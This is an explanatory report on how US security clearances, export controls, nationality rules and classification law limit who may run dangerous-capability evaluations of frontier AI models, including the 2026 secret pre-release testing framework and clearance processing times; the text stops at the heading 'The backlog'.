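# Security clearances, nationality limits and export-control rules on who may assess dangerous AI capabilities

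## Who tests AI for weapons-relevant abilities, and which rules reach them

Dangerous-capability assessment tests whether AI systems could materially help someone cause mass harm, above all with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. AI companies, outside contractors and government bodies run these tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, often in the weeks before release. The work needs people who know how to grow a pathogen or break into a network. Governments restricted the sharing of much of that knowledge long before language models existed, and rules meant for weapons scientists, exporters and pathogen laboratories now apply to the people who test AI.

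Most frontier models come from American companies, so American law largely determines who may test them. In *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may now be increasing the danger, because many leading biosecurity experts are foreign nationals and American companies cannot freely share test material with them. All three are lawyers making a legal argument. They show where the rules could restrict testing and cite OpenAI's October 2025 complaint to the White House about "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing", but they do not report how many tests companies delayed, narrowed or dropped.

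### The tests and what they leave behind

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, describes the main methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year of work.

The quickest method is the expert question set. Specialists write open-ended questions and a rubric listing what a full or partial answer must contain. A second language model marks the answers, and staff check its marks against those of human experts. A recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the contractor Scale AI made with the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it, and the best got roughly 67% right. Scale keeps the questions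 private because a model trained on them would score too well.

In expert red teaming, a specialist talks with the model at length. She may ask for help with each step of a fixed scenario, or start from a broad goal and see how much the model will help. This tests the model in more depth than a question set but covers fewer topics, and UK AISI usually tries each scenario only once.

In a multi-step agent task, testers connect the model to software tools and let it work through a job by itself. Bloomfield and colleagues describe biological tasks in which the model must design pathogen sequences and draft matching laboratory protocols. Cyber tasks simulate network attacks. The agent must get into a target computer system and find a planted piece of data, called a "flag", which makes success easy to score automatically.

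An uplift study compares how well people do a task with AI help and with ordinary tools such as internet search. It comes closest to showing whether the model makes a person more dangerous, which is what a government wants to know. But these studies are slow, and testers have to choose harmless tasks and then argue that success at them is evidence of ability at harmful ones.

UK AISI aims to finish and report on automated tests in one to two weeks, and allows several weeks for full expert red teaming and uplift studies. Bloomfield and colleagues note that an export licence can take a month or more. A security clearance usually takes longer. An evaluator who needs either and does not already have it will probably miss the test.

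All of these methods produce documents: the prompts, transcripts of the model's answers, rubrics (in effect, answer keys to questions about weapons), the tricks that got round the model's safeguards, and the final report. The tests are based on threat models, which UK AISI says often draw on highly sensitive information about routes to harm and the people who might take them. The institute also warns that evaluators' work may produce an AI system more dangerous than the one they started with.

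The law seldom regulates AI testing itself. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, sets up voluntary government testing and expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. The rules apply instead to documents, the unreleased model, or physical materials such as pathogens. An evaluator can therefore work on a testing team for months before any of these rules apply to her, and then become subject to one because a colleague forwards her a transcript.

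### Who does the testing

Company staff have the deepest access and do a great deal of the testing. Companies also bring in outsiders. Bloomfield and colleagues name Deloitte Consulting and Nemesys Insights among the contractors for biological tests. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list specialist organisations such as Irregular, which focuses on cyber evaluations, and METR, which measures how far a model can carry out substantial tasks on its own. Academics also take part, often across borders. Researchers in the United States, Switzerland and Britain co-wrote the *Science* paper that exposed a weakness in the screening of synthetic DNA orders and helped to patch it.

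The British government has the most experience testing AI models. UK AISI assessed 30 between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Its US counterpart, CAISI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them for dangerous capabilities. Signatories to the accompanying code of practice promise outside evaluators "sufficient access", though nobody has yet settled what that means.

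US intelligence agencies are taking a larger role in government AI testing. Under the June 2026 order, officials must build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, decides which models count as "covered". DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency has since taken a key role in the voluntary programme. Officials finished the framework for that programme by early August and have kept it confidential, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that companies need not disclose whether they took part. Outsiders cannot tell how much testing now requires a clearance, though the share has presumably grown.

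### Citizen, US person, foreign person

American rules sort people in two different ways, and the difference decides many cases.

The White House's *Executive Order 12968* (1995) lets agencies clear only US citizens for access to classified information, with an exception for foreigners who have special expertise. To use the exception, an agency must have a compelling reason. It may then grant access only for named projects, and only to information that the United States would release to the person's own country.

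Export law uses a broader category, the US person. For the rules on military items, the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) defines this to include lawful permanent residents (green-card holders) and "protected individuals", a group made up of citizens, refugees and people with asylum. American companies are also US persons. Everyone else is a foreign person, including people on study and work visas, as the University of Washington's *Foreign Person* (UW Research) states. A Brazilian chemist with a green card may therefore read export-controlled test material on the same terms as a citizen, although she cannot ordinarily hold a clearance. A colleague from Brazil on a work visa is a foreign person no matter how long he has lived in the United States.

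For some purposes, the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* also counts "any person in the United States" as a United States person. A visa holder is still a foreign person when a colleague gives him controlled information, but he can be a US person when the law applies to his own actions. As a US person, he may not support the development of biological weapons anywhere in the world. Bloomfield and colleagues think honest testing should fall outside this ban, but they note that the Commerce Department has not confirmed it.

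Employers cannot avoid this complexity by hiring only citizens. The U.S. Code's *Unfair immigration-related employment practices* forbids all but the smallest employers to reject protected individuals because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Export rules alone hardly require it, since they treat green-card holders and citizens alike, but a contract that demands clearances may well do so. This protection does not cover people on work visas, though the separate ban on national-origin discrimination does.

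### Four things that people confuse

*Classified information* is information that the government has formally decided to protect, or nuclear-weapons information that the law treats as classified from its creation. To access it, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need-to-know", meaning that their work for the government requires that specific information.

*Export-controlled information* may be unmarked and stored on an ordinary company laptop. Its holder needs no clearance, but the law restricts whom she may share it with, and telling a foreign colleague in the same office can count as an export. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover know-how with both civilian and military uses, such as unpublished methods for producing ricin or the 1918 influenza virus. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)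 cover military items, including biological agents modified for military use. Both sets of rules exempt information that is already public. This is the easiest exemption to meet, but it doesn't cover confidential test results or questions that testers withhold, as good practice requires, to keep the test valid.

*Company secrets* include the unreleased model, its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and the design of its safeguards. The company decides who may see them, through contracts and its own security policy. Deeper access lets evaluators learn more about a model, but it would also reveal more to anyone who stole their credentials. Hurel and colleagues describe a range from "black-box" access, where the tester only sends queries and reads answers, to "white-box" access, which includes the weights and training data. UK AISI manages this risk through named access lists and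 code names for each company and exercise.

*Regulated materials* are physical items, such as the pathogens and toxins on the US list of "select agents". Nobody may possess these without federal registration, and a person must pass an FBI check, called the security risk assessment, before handling them, though not before reading about them.

The same item can fall into several categories. A transcript in which an unreleased model explains how to produce a listed toxin is a company secret, and it may also be export-controlled. A nondisclosure agreement meets the company's requirements but doesn't satisfy the export rules. Sometimes the model itself is controlled, as with the US government's June 2026 directive to Anthropic.

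The White House can also keep a model from foreign testers simply by asking. In September 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until US agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, relaying a Politico report. Anthropic did not supply its Claude Mythos 5.1, and the British staff's own vetting made no difference to this.

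### The gates

The table lists the main American requirements and the British rule for government posts. The two export regimes treat nationality differently. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that the EAR use a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while ITAR count every citizenship the person has ever held.

| Gate | What triggers it | Who decides | What it asks about nationality | What happens to someone who fails |
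|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | Classified questions, threat information or results | The government agency responsible | US citizenship, with a narrow exception | She gets no classified material; other work stays open |
| EAR | Sharing unpublished dual-use know-how with a foreign person | The employer at first; the Commerce Department if a licence is necessary | Most recent citizenship or permanent residence | The employer withholds the material |
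| ITAR | Sharing technical data on military items with a foreign person | The employer at first; then the State Department | Every citizenship, past and present, and current permanent residence | The employer withholds the material |
| Export control on the model | A government rule or letter that covers the model | The Commerce Department | Whether the user is a foreign person | She cannot use the model without a licence |
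| Pathogen check | Access to select agents | The FBI checks; federal programme officials approve | Whether she is a national of a state that Washington lists as a sponsor of terrorism; green-card holders are exempt | She cannot handle those agents; harmless substitutes remain |
| Government post | A job at a state testing body | The hiring department and its vetting staff | Usually citizenship in the US; civil-service nationality rules in the UK | She does not get the post |
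| Company vetting | Unreleased models and in-house test material | The company | Whatever export rules and contracts require, within anti-discrimination law | She is not hired, or joins another team |
| Research-security policy | Federal research money and foreign affiliations | The funding agency and the university | Foreign ties, at least formally, more than citizenship | She may lose the grant or her place on the project |

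No office grants a permission that covers all eight. An American with a security clearance can still fail a company's vetting, and a foreign scientist who passes it may still need an export licence to read a colleague's notes.

Suppose an American AI company wants a British virologist to join its biological testing team, living in San Francisco on a work visa. The company has to vet her before giving her access to an unreleased model, and its lawyers have to check whether any export control covers that model. Because she is a foreign person, they must also review the prompts, transcripts and rubrics her teammates write, first under the EAR and then under ITAR, and consider any other passport she holds or has held. The prompts she writes herself raise the question of what a US person may do. If the team receives threat information from an intelligence agency, or results from the NSA's classified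 tests, she faces the citizenship rule, which has a narrow exception. If a university partner runs part of the work on a federal grant, its research-security office may ask about her ties to British institutions. If the team plans a laboratory uplift study with a listed pathogen, she must pass an FBI check and get approval from the federal select agent programme before handling it.

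## When the content of a test is classified

An AI company can write a question about nerve agents, put it to its own model and mark the answer without anyone needing a clearance. Clearances become necessary when the questions, the answer key, the threat information behind them or the results contain classified information. Under American law, information can become classified with or without an official's decision. The second possibility causes trouble when a machine can produce new technical text on request.

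### Two routes to classification

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, governs most classified information. An official with classifying authority must decide that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to describe the damage. Information is classified as Confidential if the expected damage is not serious, Secret if it is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave. The information must also fall under one of eight listed subjects, which include intelligence methods and weapons of mass destruction, and the government must own or control it, unless it was produced by or for the government.

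That last condition keeps most private AI testing unclassified. If a company's biologist writes a rubric from published papers and her own laboratory experience, officials ordinarily have no power to classify it. They may gain that power if she writes it under a government contract. If an agency gives her a classified threat report to work from, anything she copies or paraphrases from it stays classified, so one paragraph can restrict who sees a whole answer key. Officials may also classify a collection of harmless facts if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone. They might well be able to classify a government report on this basis if it ranked the steps of weapon production by how much current models help with each.

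Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, by contrast, information can be secret from the moment it is created, without anyone having to classify it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The act defines Restricted Data as "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data that the government has declassified or formally removed from the category. The definition doesn't depend on who produced the data, so read literally, it covers a physicist's notebook at home as much as a file at a weapons laboratory. The government has declassified a great deal since 1954, including most of the science behind civil reactors, so the category now mainly covers weapon design and parts of the technology for making weapons material.

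### A nuclear question from an uncleared tester

Suppose a red-teamer with a physics degree and no clearance asks an unreleased model to solve a nuclear weapon design problem. The model returns two pages of fluent text with equations and dimensions.

She probably can't tell whether the model's answer is right. She can check the general physics against textbooks, but the details that separate a working design from a plausible one are largely secret, so invented numbers look much the same to her as correct ones. There is no public answer key, and an accurate one would be classified. She can record whether the model refuses and whether it goes beyond what she finds in a library, but she can't measure how much its answer would help a weapons programme, which was the purpose of the test.

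An AI company cannot reliably check a model's answers by informally asking someone with a clearance. Under the Energy Department's "no comment" policy, people with access to classified nuclear information may not confirm or deny the accuracy of such material when it appears in public, because a confirmation would itself reveal information. A retired weapon designer employed by an AI company still has secrecy obligations. To grade an answer reliably, authorised people have to read it in an approved facility and send back a conclusion that is safe to share. The National Nuclear Security Administration has worked with Anthropic on nuclear risk in roughly this way.

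She also has a legal problem, and may not know it. If the text is accurate and covers something the government has not declassified, it meets the Act's definition of Restricted Data on a literal reading, even though no official has reviewed it and no human wrote it. She would then be storing it on an ordinary company laptop, and forwarding the transcript to her manager could be an unauthorised disclosure.

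The criminal provisions are narrower than the definition of Restricted Data. The main offence is communicating the data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or with reason to believe it will be used in one of those ways. A tester who reports an alarming answer to her company's safety team is far from meeting that requirement. But current and former government employees and contractors commit a lesser offence if they knowingly give Restricted Data to an unauthorised person when they have reason to know what it is, whatever their motive. That group includes former weapons scientists, the people a company would most like to hire for this work.

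All of that is in the statute, but it is much less certain whether the Act can validly restrict information that private people work out for themselves. In the leading case, *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge ordered *The Progressive* magazine not to print an article on the hydrogen bomb that Howard Morland, a journalist without a clearance, had pieced together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published a letter with similar material, and no appeals court ruled on the principle. Critics argue that the First Amendment does not allow the government to control a citizen's deductions, but the government has never given up its claim that the Act covers them.

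Language models raise questions that nobody had to consider in 1979. One is whether a model's output counts as data "concerning" a weapon if nobody can say whether it is true. Another is whether a company possesses Restricted Data if its model's weights could produce some on request. If it does, storing the model could be a problem even if nobody ever asks it about weapons. No court appears to have decided either question, and the intent requirements make prosecution of an honest tester unlikely. Still, a cautious company lawyer would probably tell uncleared staff to stop at textbook physics, and they would learn very little about the danger from a test that limited.

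### Biology, chemistry and cyber

Biology is far more open. Executive Order 13526 bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security, and virologists routinely publish their methods. An uncleared virologist can therefore write a hard question about growing a virus and grade the answer confidently, although export law may restrict whom she shares it with.

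The tester usually lacks the threat assessment. Intelligence agencies may know which groups have tried to make a weapon, where they got stuck and what they were still missing. The agencies classify much of this because publishing it would expose their sources. Without this information, her team can establish that a model gives good advice on a particular step but has to guess whether that step is what stops real attackers, so an accurate test may still measure the wrong thing. The same problem arises in chemistry, although the DualChem question set shows how much testers can do without classified material.

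Much of what a cyber tester needs is public. Security researchers publish vulnerabilities and attack tools, and competitions supply practice targets. A cyber test becomes classified when it draws on knowledge that only the government has, such as an unpublished flaw held by an intelligence agency, a technique for getting into a foreign network, or the performance of the agency's own operators as a basis for comparison. A private company can run a demanding cyber evaluation without cleared staff, but it can't learn from that evaluation whether its model matches the best government hackers.

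On technical grounds alone, classified testing should matter more in the nuclear field than in the other three, but in 2026 the White House chose cyber for its new classified benchmark.

### How testing became more secret in 2026

CAISI already had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the new agreements allow testing in classified environments. By then, CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Companies also supply it with versions that have reduced safeguards.

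In a classified environment, government scientists can use approved computers to ask the model questions that contain secrets and check its answers against classified information that uncleared testers lack. The transcript stays in that environment, and the company's own engineers cannot read it unless they are also cleared. They may therefore learn that their model did worryingly well without learning which tasks it did well on.

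The Commerce Department announced the agreements on 5 May. By 11 May the announcement was no longer on the department's website, according to a Reuters check published in CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The department gave no immediate explanation. The Wall Street Journal later reported that White House officials had ordered the removal.

On 2 June the President signed Executive Order 14409, the order on voluntary testing introduced earlier. It requires the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian government networks, to build a classified cyber benchmark and work out the threshold above which the NSA's director declares a model "covered". Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The benchmark doesn't cover biological, chemical or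 nuclear capabilities.

The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". These are selected organisations that receive the model early, partly so that they can strengthen their defences. News reports often describe the period as 30 days before release, but public release could come later still. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, an earlier proposal had set the review at 90 days, and companies may find participation close to compulsory in practice because refusing could damage their reputation and attract national-security scrutiny.

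CAISI had only a small part in this. Its parent institute is only consulted on the benchmark and the framework, as Horizon notes in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for people considering government work. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should handle evaluation. Horizon also says that the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, could host classified evaluations if CAISI's role shrinks, since they have secure facilities and experts in all the weapons fields.

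About a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. The story, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, adds that the centre kept testing models internally and that some officials saw the instruction as a move by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over evaluation. It is therefore hard to know how much of the instruction came from a security judgement and how much from rivalry between offices.

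The wire report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) says that Congress began asking in August why the centre's reports had stopped, and that the centre had still not resumed publishing in November. Two former officials told the reporter that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

An unpublished assessment is not necessarily classified. If the centre's reports contain nothing classified, an official could share one with a foreign academic, subject to the export rules and any promise of confidentiality to the company. Only classified material requires a clearance, and it is not yet clear how much of the withheld material is classified.

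### The framework that nobody outside may read

The clearest example of this confusion is the voluntary framework, which the White House has kept confidential. In early August an unnamed White House official told Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The order had marked the benchmark as classified, but not the framework.

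On 4 August, officials explained the framework to staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia at the White House. The companies present agreed to it, Fortune (2026) reported. Some of the contents leaked the same day. According to unnamed people briefed on the meetings, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but defines neither term clearly. It excludes models whose weights anyone can download. During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them and limits on employee access. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to send models close to their public form rather than early versions.

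Those limits could reduce the number of people who can work on the tests, even if nobody needs a clearance. It isn't clear whose employees the limits apply to. It was also unclear in August whether a foreign government could become a trusted partner. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that the British government did not answer when asked and the European Union declined to comment.

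Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), the group argued that the order classifies only the method for deciding which models are covered. It wrote that the framework "appears to be unclassified", since officials had acknowledged it and disclosed it to private companies. It also argued that the matter was urgent because companies were already sending new models through a review whose rules outsiders could not examine before the models were released.

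On 30 October, officials refused to produce the documents despite a September agreement with the group, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the accompanying index, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, all withheld in full. One is the framework, a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access to a model.

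The government relied partly on Exemption 1 of the Act for the framework and the messages. That exemption protects only information properly classified under an executive order, so the government is now in effect claiming that at least part of the framework is classified. This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. If the document was already classified then, the company staff who went through it at the White House should have had clearances. Alternatively, officials may have classified it later. Executive Order 13526 lets an agency do that even after someone has requested a document, if a senior official takes part and the agency considers each document separately. Bot Mutiny's account of the index doesn't establish which happened, and it mentions no court ruling on the claim. The government also cited exemptions covering cyber information-sharing law, commercial secrets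 and internal deliberation, so it might withhold the pages even if a judge rejected the classification argument.

### What secrecy protects, and what it prevents

The case for secrecy is strongest for the questions and answers. A good weapons question shows which problems matter, and a correct answer key is a set of instructions. Publishing them would also spoil the test for later models. Semafor argues in a commentary on the framework that a government would also want to keep cyber findings private, because a head start could be strategically valuable for both attack and defence. If government testers learn in the weeks before release that a model can break into a certain kind of system, they can repair American networks first and may also gain a tool for use against others.

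The same commentary sets out the critics' point that no government approves medicines or cars by secret methods. Its author suspects, however, that officials have little to hide yet, because the science is immature and companies hold most of the knowledge. Even if that is right, it is a poor argument for keeping the rules secret, because weak methods need outside criticism all the more.

Mingyan Liu makes a more specific objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it, and nobody outside government has the access and expertise to catch a mistake. A benchmark that is too easy would send harmless models through a review they don't need, while one that misses an important ability would let a dangerous model reach the public with no special attention.

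Secrecy also raises fears of favouritism. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) writes that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release their products and which customers get them first, with no oversight from Congress or outside experts. That claim goes further than the text of the order, which disclaims any power to license models. But a company that believes it has been treated unfairly would struggle to prove it, because the criteria are unpublished.

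The argument for secrecy is good for test items and for methods that intelligence agencies use elsewhere. It is fairly good for the exact threshold, because a developer who knew it could tune a model to score just below it. It looks weak for the rules on who may handle a model, how long the review lasts and how an organisation qualifies as a trusted partner. Partners' names are a harder case, since the government says it took them from companies' confidential customer lists, but officials could publish the qualifying criteria without the names. Overall scores could often be published too, as Scale AI has done for DualChem.

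Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors of the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish the criteria for trusted partners. She accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money.

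This would provide a second opinion on the NSA's judgement and seems workable, but it would do little for a foreign virologist or an uncleared network specialist. The assessors would need clearances to see the classified benchmark, so almost all of them would still be American citizens who already hold a clearance or can wait for one.

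## How a security clearance is obtained and how long it takes

A security clearance is a government's decision that a specific person may see classified information up to a stated level. In early 2025, the United States took an average of 206 days to issue a first Top Secret clearance, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. Because the wait is so long, classified testing depends on people who already hold a clearance or qualify for a shortcut.

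### From sponsor to decision

People can't apply for a clearance on their own. A federal agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor them for a particular job, according to *Security Clearance Levels Explained*, USFCR's guide for government contractors. The 1995 executive order on access to classified information lets agencies request a clearance only for a "demonstrated, foreseeable need" and requires them to keep the number of cleared people to a minimum. Each additional clearance increases the risk of a leak and requires an investigation that costs money. But the rule makes it harder for an independent biologist to help with classified tests, because she can't get cleared before finding the work, and a manager in a hurry will prefer someone who already has a clearance.

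Once she has a sponsor, she fills in a long questionnaire about her homes, jobs, relatives, foreign travel and contacts, debts, drug use and any criminal record. Mistakes on the form delay the process. Investigators sent back 2.9% of submissions between April and June 2026, and each rejection took an average of 12.5 days to sort out, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting reform.

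The applicant's background is then investigated, usually by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out about 95% of federal background investigations. The CIA, the FBI and the NSA do some or all of their own. For a Secret clearance, investigators mainly check records. For Top Secret, they also interview the applicant and people who know her. Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, by a former intelligence official, lists employers, neighbours, friends and family among the people investigators may question. The CIA also requires a polygraph test.

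An official called an adjudicator then compares the findings with 13 published guidelines, which cover areas such as foreign influence, money, drugs and honesty. The adjudicator considers the applicant's whole life, including how long ago events happened, and must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security. DCSA (2025) says it makes 85% of clearance decisions.

A Top Secret clearance does not by itself give access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), the intelligence that agencies hold in restricted channels. The agency that controls a compartment must agree that the clearance holder needs access, brief them on its rules and have them sign a further nondisclosure agreement. Contractors find this step slow. Their representatives told a March meeting of the government and industry committee on contractor security that the military departments had made no progress on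 it for more than a year (minutes in NISPPAC, 2026). An Air Force pilot had cut the processing time by 60–80%, and a defence official promised to press the other services to copy it.

Once a specialist is cleared, computers check her records for as long as she holds the clearance. This "continuous vetting" has largely replaced the full reinvestigation that holders used to face every few years. An alert about an arrest or a debt goes to a human reviewer. Until it is resolved, it can stop her from moving to a new project, so she may be unavailable when a test begins even though her clearance is valid.

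### Foreign relatives, second passports and past drug use

The guideline on foreign influence is one of several that cause particular trouble for scientists. Adjudicators ask whether a foreign government could pressure the applicant through a relative, friend or colleague abroad. A virologist who trained in two countries and writes papers with colleagues in five has many contacts to report. These contacts don't automatically disqualify her. The adjudicator considers which countries are involved, how close the ties are and how strong her ties to the United States are, so a brother in Toronto matters far less than a brother in a Chinese military laboratory. But investigators have to look into more people, so her case will probably take longer than average.

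Under the current guidelines, issued in 2017, dual citizenship does not by itself disqualify an applicant. Applicants can run into trouble if they hide it, use the foreign passport to enter or leave the United States, or act in ways that suggest a preference for the other country.

Drug use matters most when it is recent. Federal law bars agencies from clearing a current unlawful user of a controlled substance, even if state law allows the use. Agencies weigh past use, along with its frequency and the applicant's intention to stop. Lying about drug use is a separate ground for refusal and often a more serious one. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, an Institute for Law & AI study of how the government could call up AI experts in a crisis, warns that the drug rules may disqualify or deter specialists from places such as Silicon Valley. It recommends that agencies look back over a shorter period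 or grant more waivers.

Outright refusals are rare. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals gives contractors a hearing before they are refused a clearance or lose one. At the March meeting, its director said that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. In the previous year his office had reviewed 1,024 draft statements of the government's reasons for refusal and rejected 90 as factually or legally inaccurate.

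The 98% figure covers everyone from truck mechanics to nuclear physicists, and it mixes new applicants with people who have passed before. It leaves out people who never apply because they expect to fail, who give up while waiting, or whom no employer will sponsor because their case looks slow. The figure is therefore good evidence that an ordinary American scientist who completes the process will get a clearance, but a poor guide to how many scientists never start or finish it.

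### The employer's clearance and the secure room

A company must have a facility clearance before its staff can handle classified information, even if they hold personal clearances. According to National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101*, a government customer or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company and show that a specific contract requires the access. Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship request, the company has 20 days to submit its founding documents, an ownership chart, a security agreement, a list of its key managers and a declaration of its foreign interests.

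DCSA examines the whole chain of ownership, including parent companies and private-equity backers. An AI developer with a foreign sovereign wealth fund among its investors would have to declare the stake and might have to accept limits on the investor's influence. The declaration must also cover agreements with foreign persons, and contractors said at the March meeting that this requirement was broad enough to need months of internal work. The company's most senior manager and its security officer must hold clearances, so both must be US citizens.

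Staff may read compartmented intelligence only in an accredited facility with controlled entry and protection against eavesdropping. Contractors reported that accreditation takes 12 to 18 months, longer than any average for clearing a person. The facility's computers need separate approval, which takes DCSA 64 days on average. A company starting with no facility clearance, accredited room or cleared staff would probably need well over a year before one of its engineers could read a classified test result on its own premises.

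Sharing facilities is quicker than building them. Congress has set up a pilot programme that lets small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a commercial provider's approved systems. An AI company can also send its cleared staff to a government site. Both arrangements suit a small group of evaluators who occasionally need to read results, but they work less well for a company that wants its safety engineers to go back and forth between a classified result and the model all day.

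### The Energy Department's Q clearance

Nuclear-weapons information has its own clearance system. Under the Atomic Energy Act, access to Restricted Data requires a separate authorisation, which the Energy Department issues at two levels. L, the lower level, requires roughly the same investigation as a Secret clearance. Q requires the same investigation as a Top Secret clearance and can give access to the most sensitive weapon data.

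The Energy Department makes its own clearance decisions and runs its own appeals, but it applies the same national guidelines as other agencies. Because Q and Top Secret clearances require the same investigation, the department can often grant a Q without a new one if another agency has recently investigated the person. But Top Secret clearance with SCI access doesn't by itself allow an intelligence analyst to read weapon design data, and a Q doesn't by itself allow a weapon designer to read intelligence about terrorist groups. The department also divides weapon data into further categories and gives Q holders access to each one only if their work requires it.

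A full test of whether a model could help a terrorist build a nuclear device would require both kinds of knowledge. Few people are likely to hold all the necessary permissions, so the officials in charge would have to divide the work or arrange extra access well before they receive the model.

### The exception for non-citizens

A contractor can seek an exception to the citizenship rule for a foreign employee, called a "limited access authorisation". The contractor must show that the employee has a rare skill, that the project urgently needs it and that no cleared or clearable citizen is readily available. Investigators must also be able to check the past ten years of the employee's life, which may be impossible if she spent them in a country that won't cooperate.

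The authorisation covers information only up to Secret, and it excludes Restricted Data, intelligence information and communications-security material. These exclusions cover almost all the information that makes classified AI testing worth doing. A Canadian virologist could in principle read a Secret Defense Department study of laboratory equipment for a named contract, but not the intelligence on who is trying to buy that equipment. A Canadian nuclear physicist with the same authorisation could not see the Restricted Data needed to check a model's answers.

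The Institute for Law & AI says the citizenship rule excludes a significant portion of AI experts living in America. A foreign expert who plans to stay can realistically get a clearance only by naturalising, which takes years.

### How long it takes

The fastest 90% of initial Top Secret cases took an average of 206 days between January and March 2025, against a goal of 114 days. Czyz (2026) reported this in *Personnel Vetting*, testimony of 24 February 2026 from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Times had lengthened since fiscal year 2022, and agencies had missed their goals for the investigation stage of both Secret and Top Secret cases since 2021.

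Newer figures are better. The Performance Accountability Council's progress report gives these averages, again for the fastest 90%, measured from the start of the paperwork to the recorded decision.

| Period | Top Secret level (days) | Secret level (days) |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 206 | 122 |
| April–June 2025 | 201 | 120 |
| July–September 2025 | 220 | 109 |
| October–December 2025 | 205 | 92 |
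| January–March 2026 | 148 | 85 |
| April–June 2026 (projected) | 146 | 82 |
| Current target | 75 | 40 |

Contractors wait longer, and most people who test AI outside government would count as contractors. For October to December 2025, ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance Q1 2026 update* (2026) gives 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret. DCSA now counts every case instead of dropping the slowest tenth, and ClearanceJobs later reported that contractors wait 243 days for Top Secret and 197 for Secret by this method. These figures can't safely be compared directly with the older ones, but 243 days is probably the best single estimate for an AI company's employee. A new civil servant will probably wait closer to the council's 146 days.

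There is some reason to doubt all of these figures. In December 2025 GAO found that more than 60% of the clearance data it reviewed was unreliable. The Performance Accountability Council has also published inconsistent figures. For January to March 2026, its latest report gives 90 days for the investigation stage of a Top Secret case, but its report for that quarter gave 57. The earlier report describes 57 as the speed reached by the end of the quarter, which may explain part of the gap. *DCSA Processing Times*, a recruiters' guide, notes that the council published the Secret average for late 2025 as 104 days and then restated it as 92. The improvement since 2025 is large enough that it is probably real, but planners shouldn't rely on any figure to the nearest fortnight.

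### The backlog

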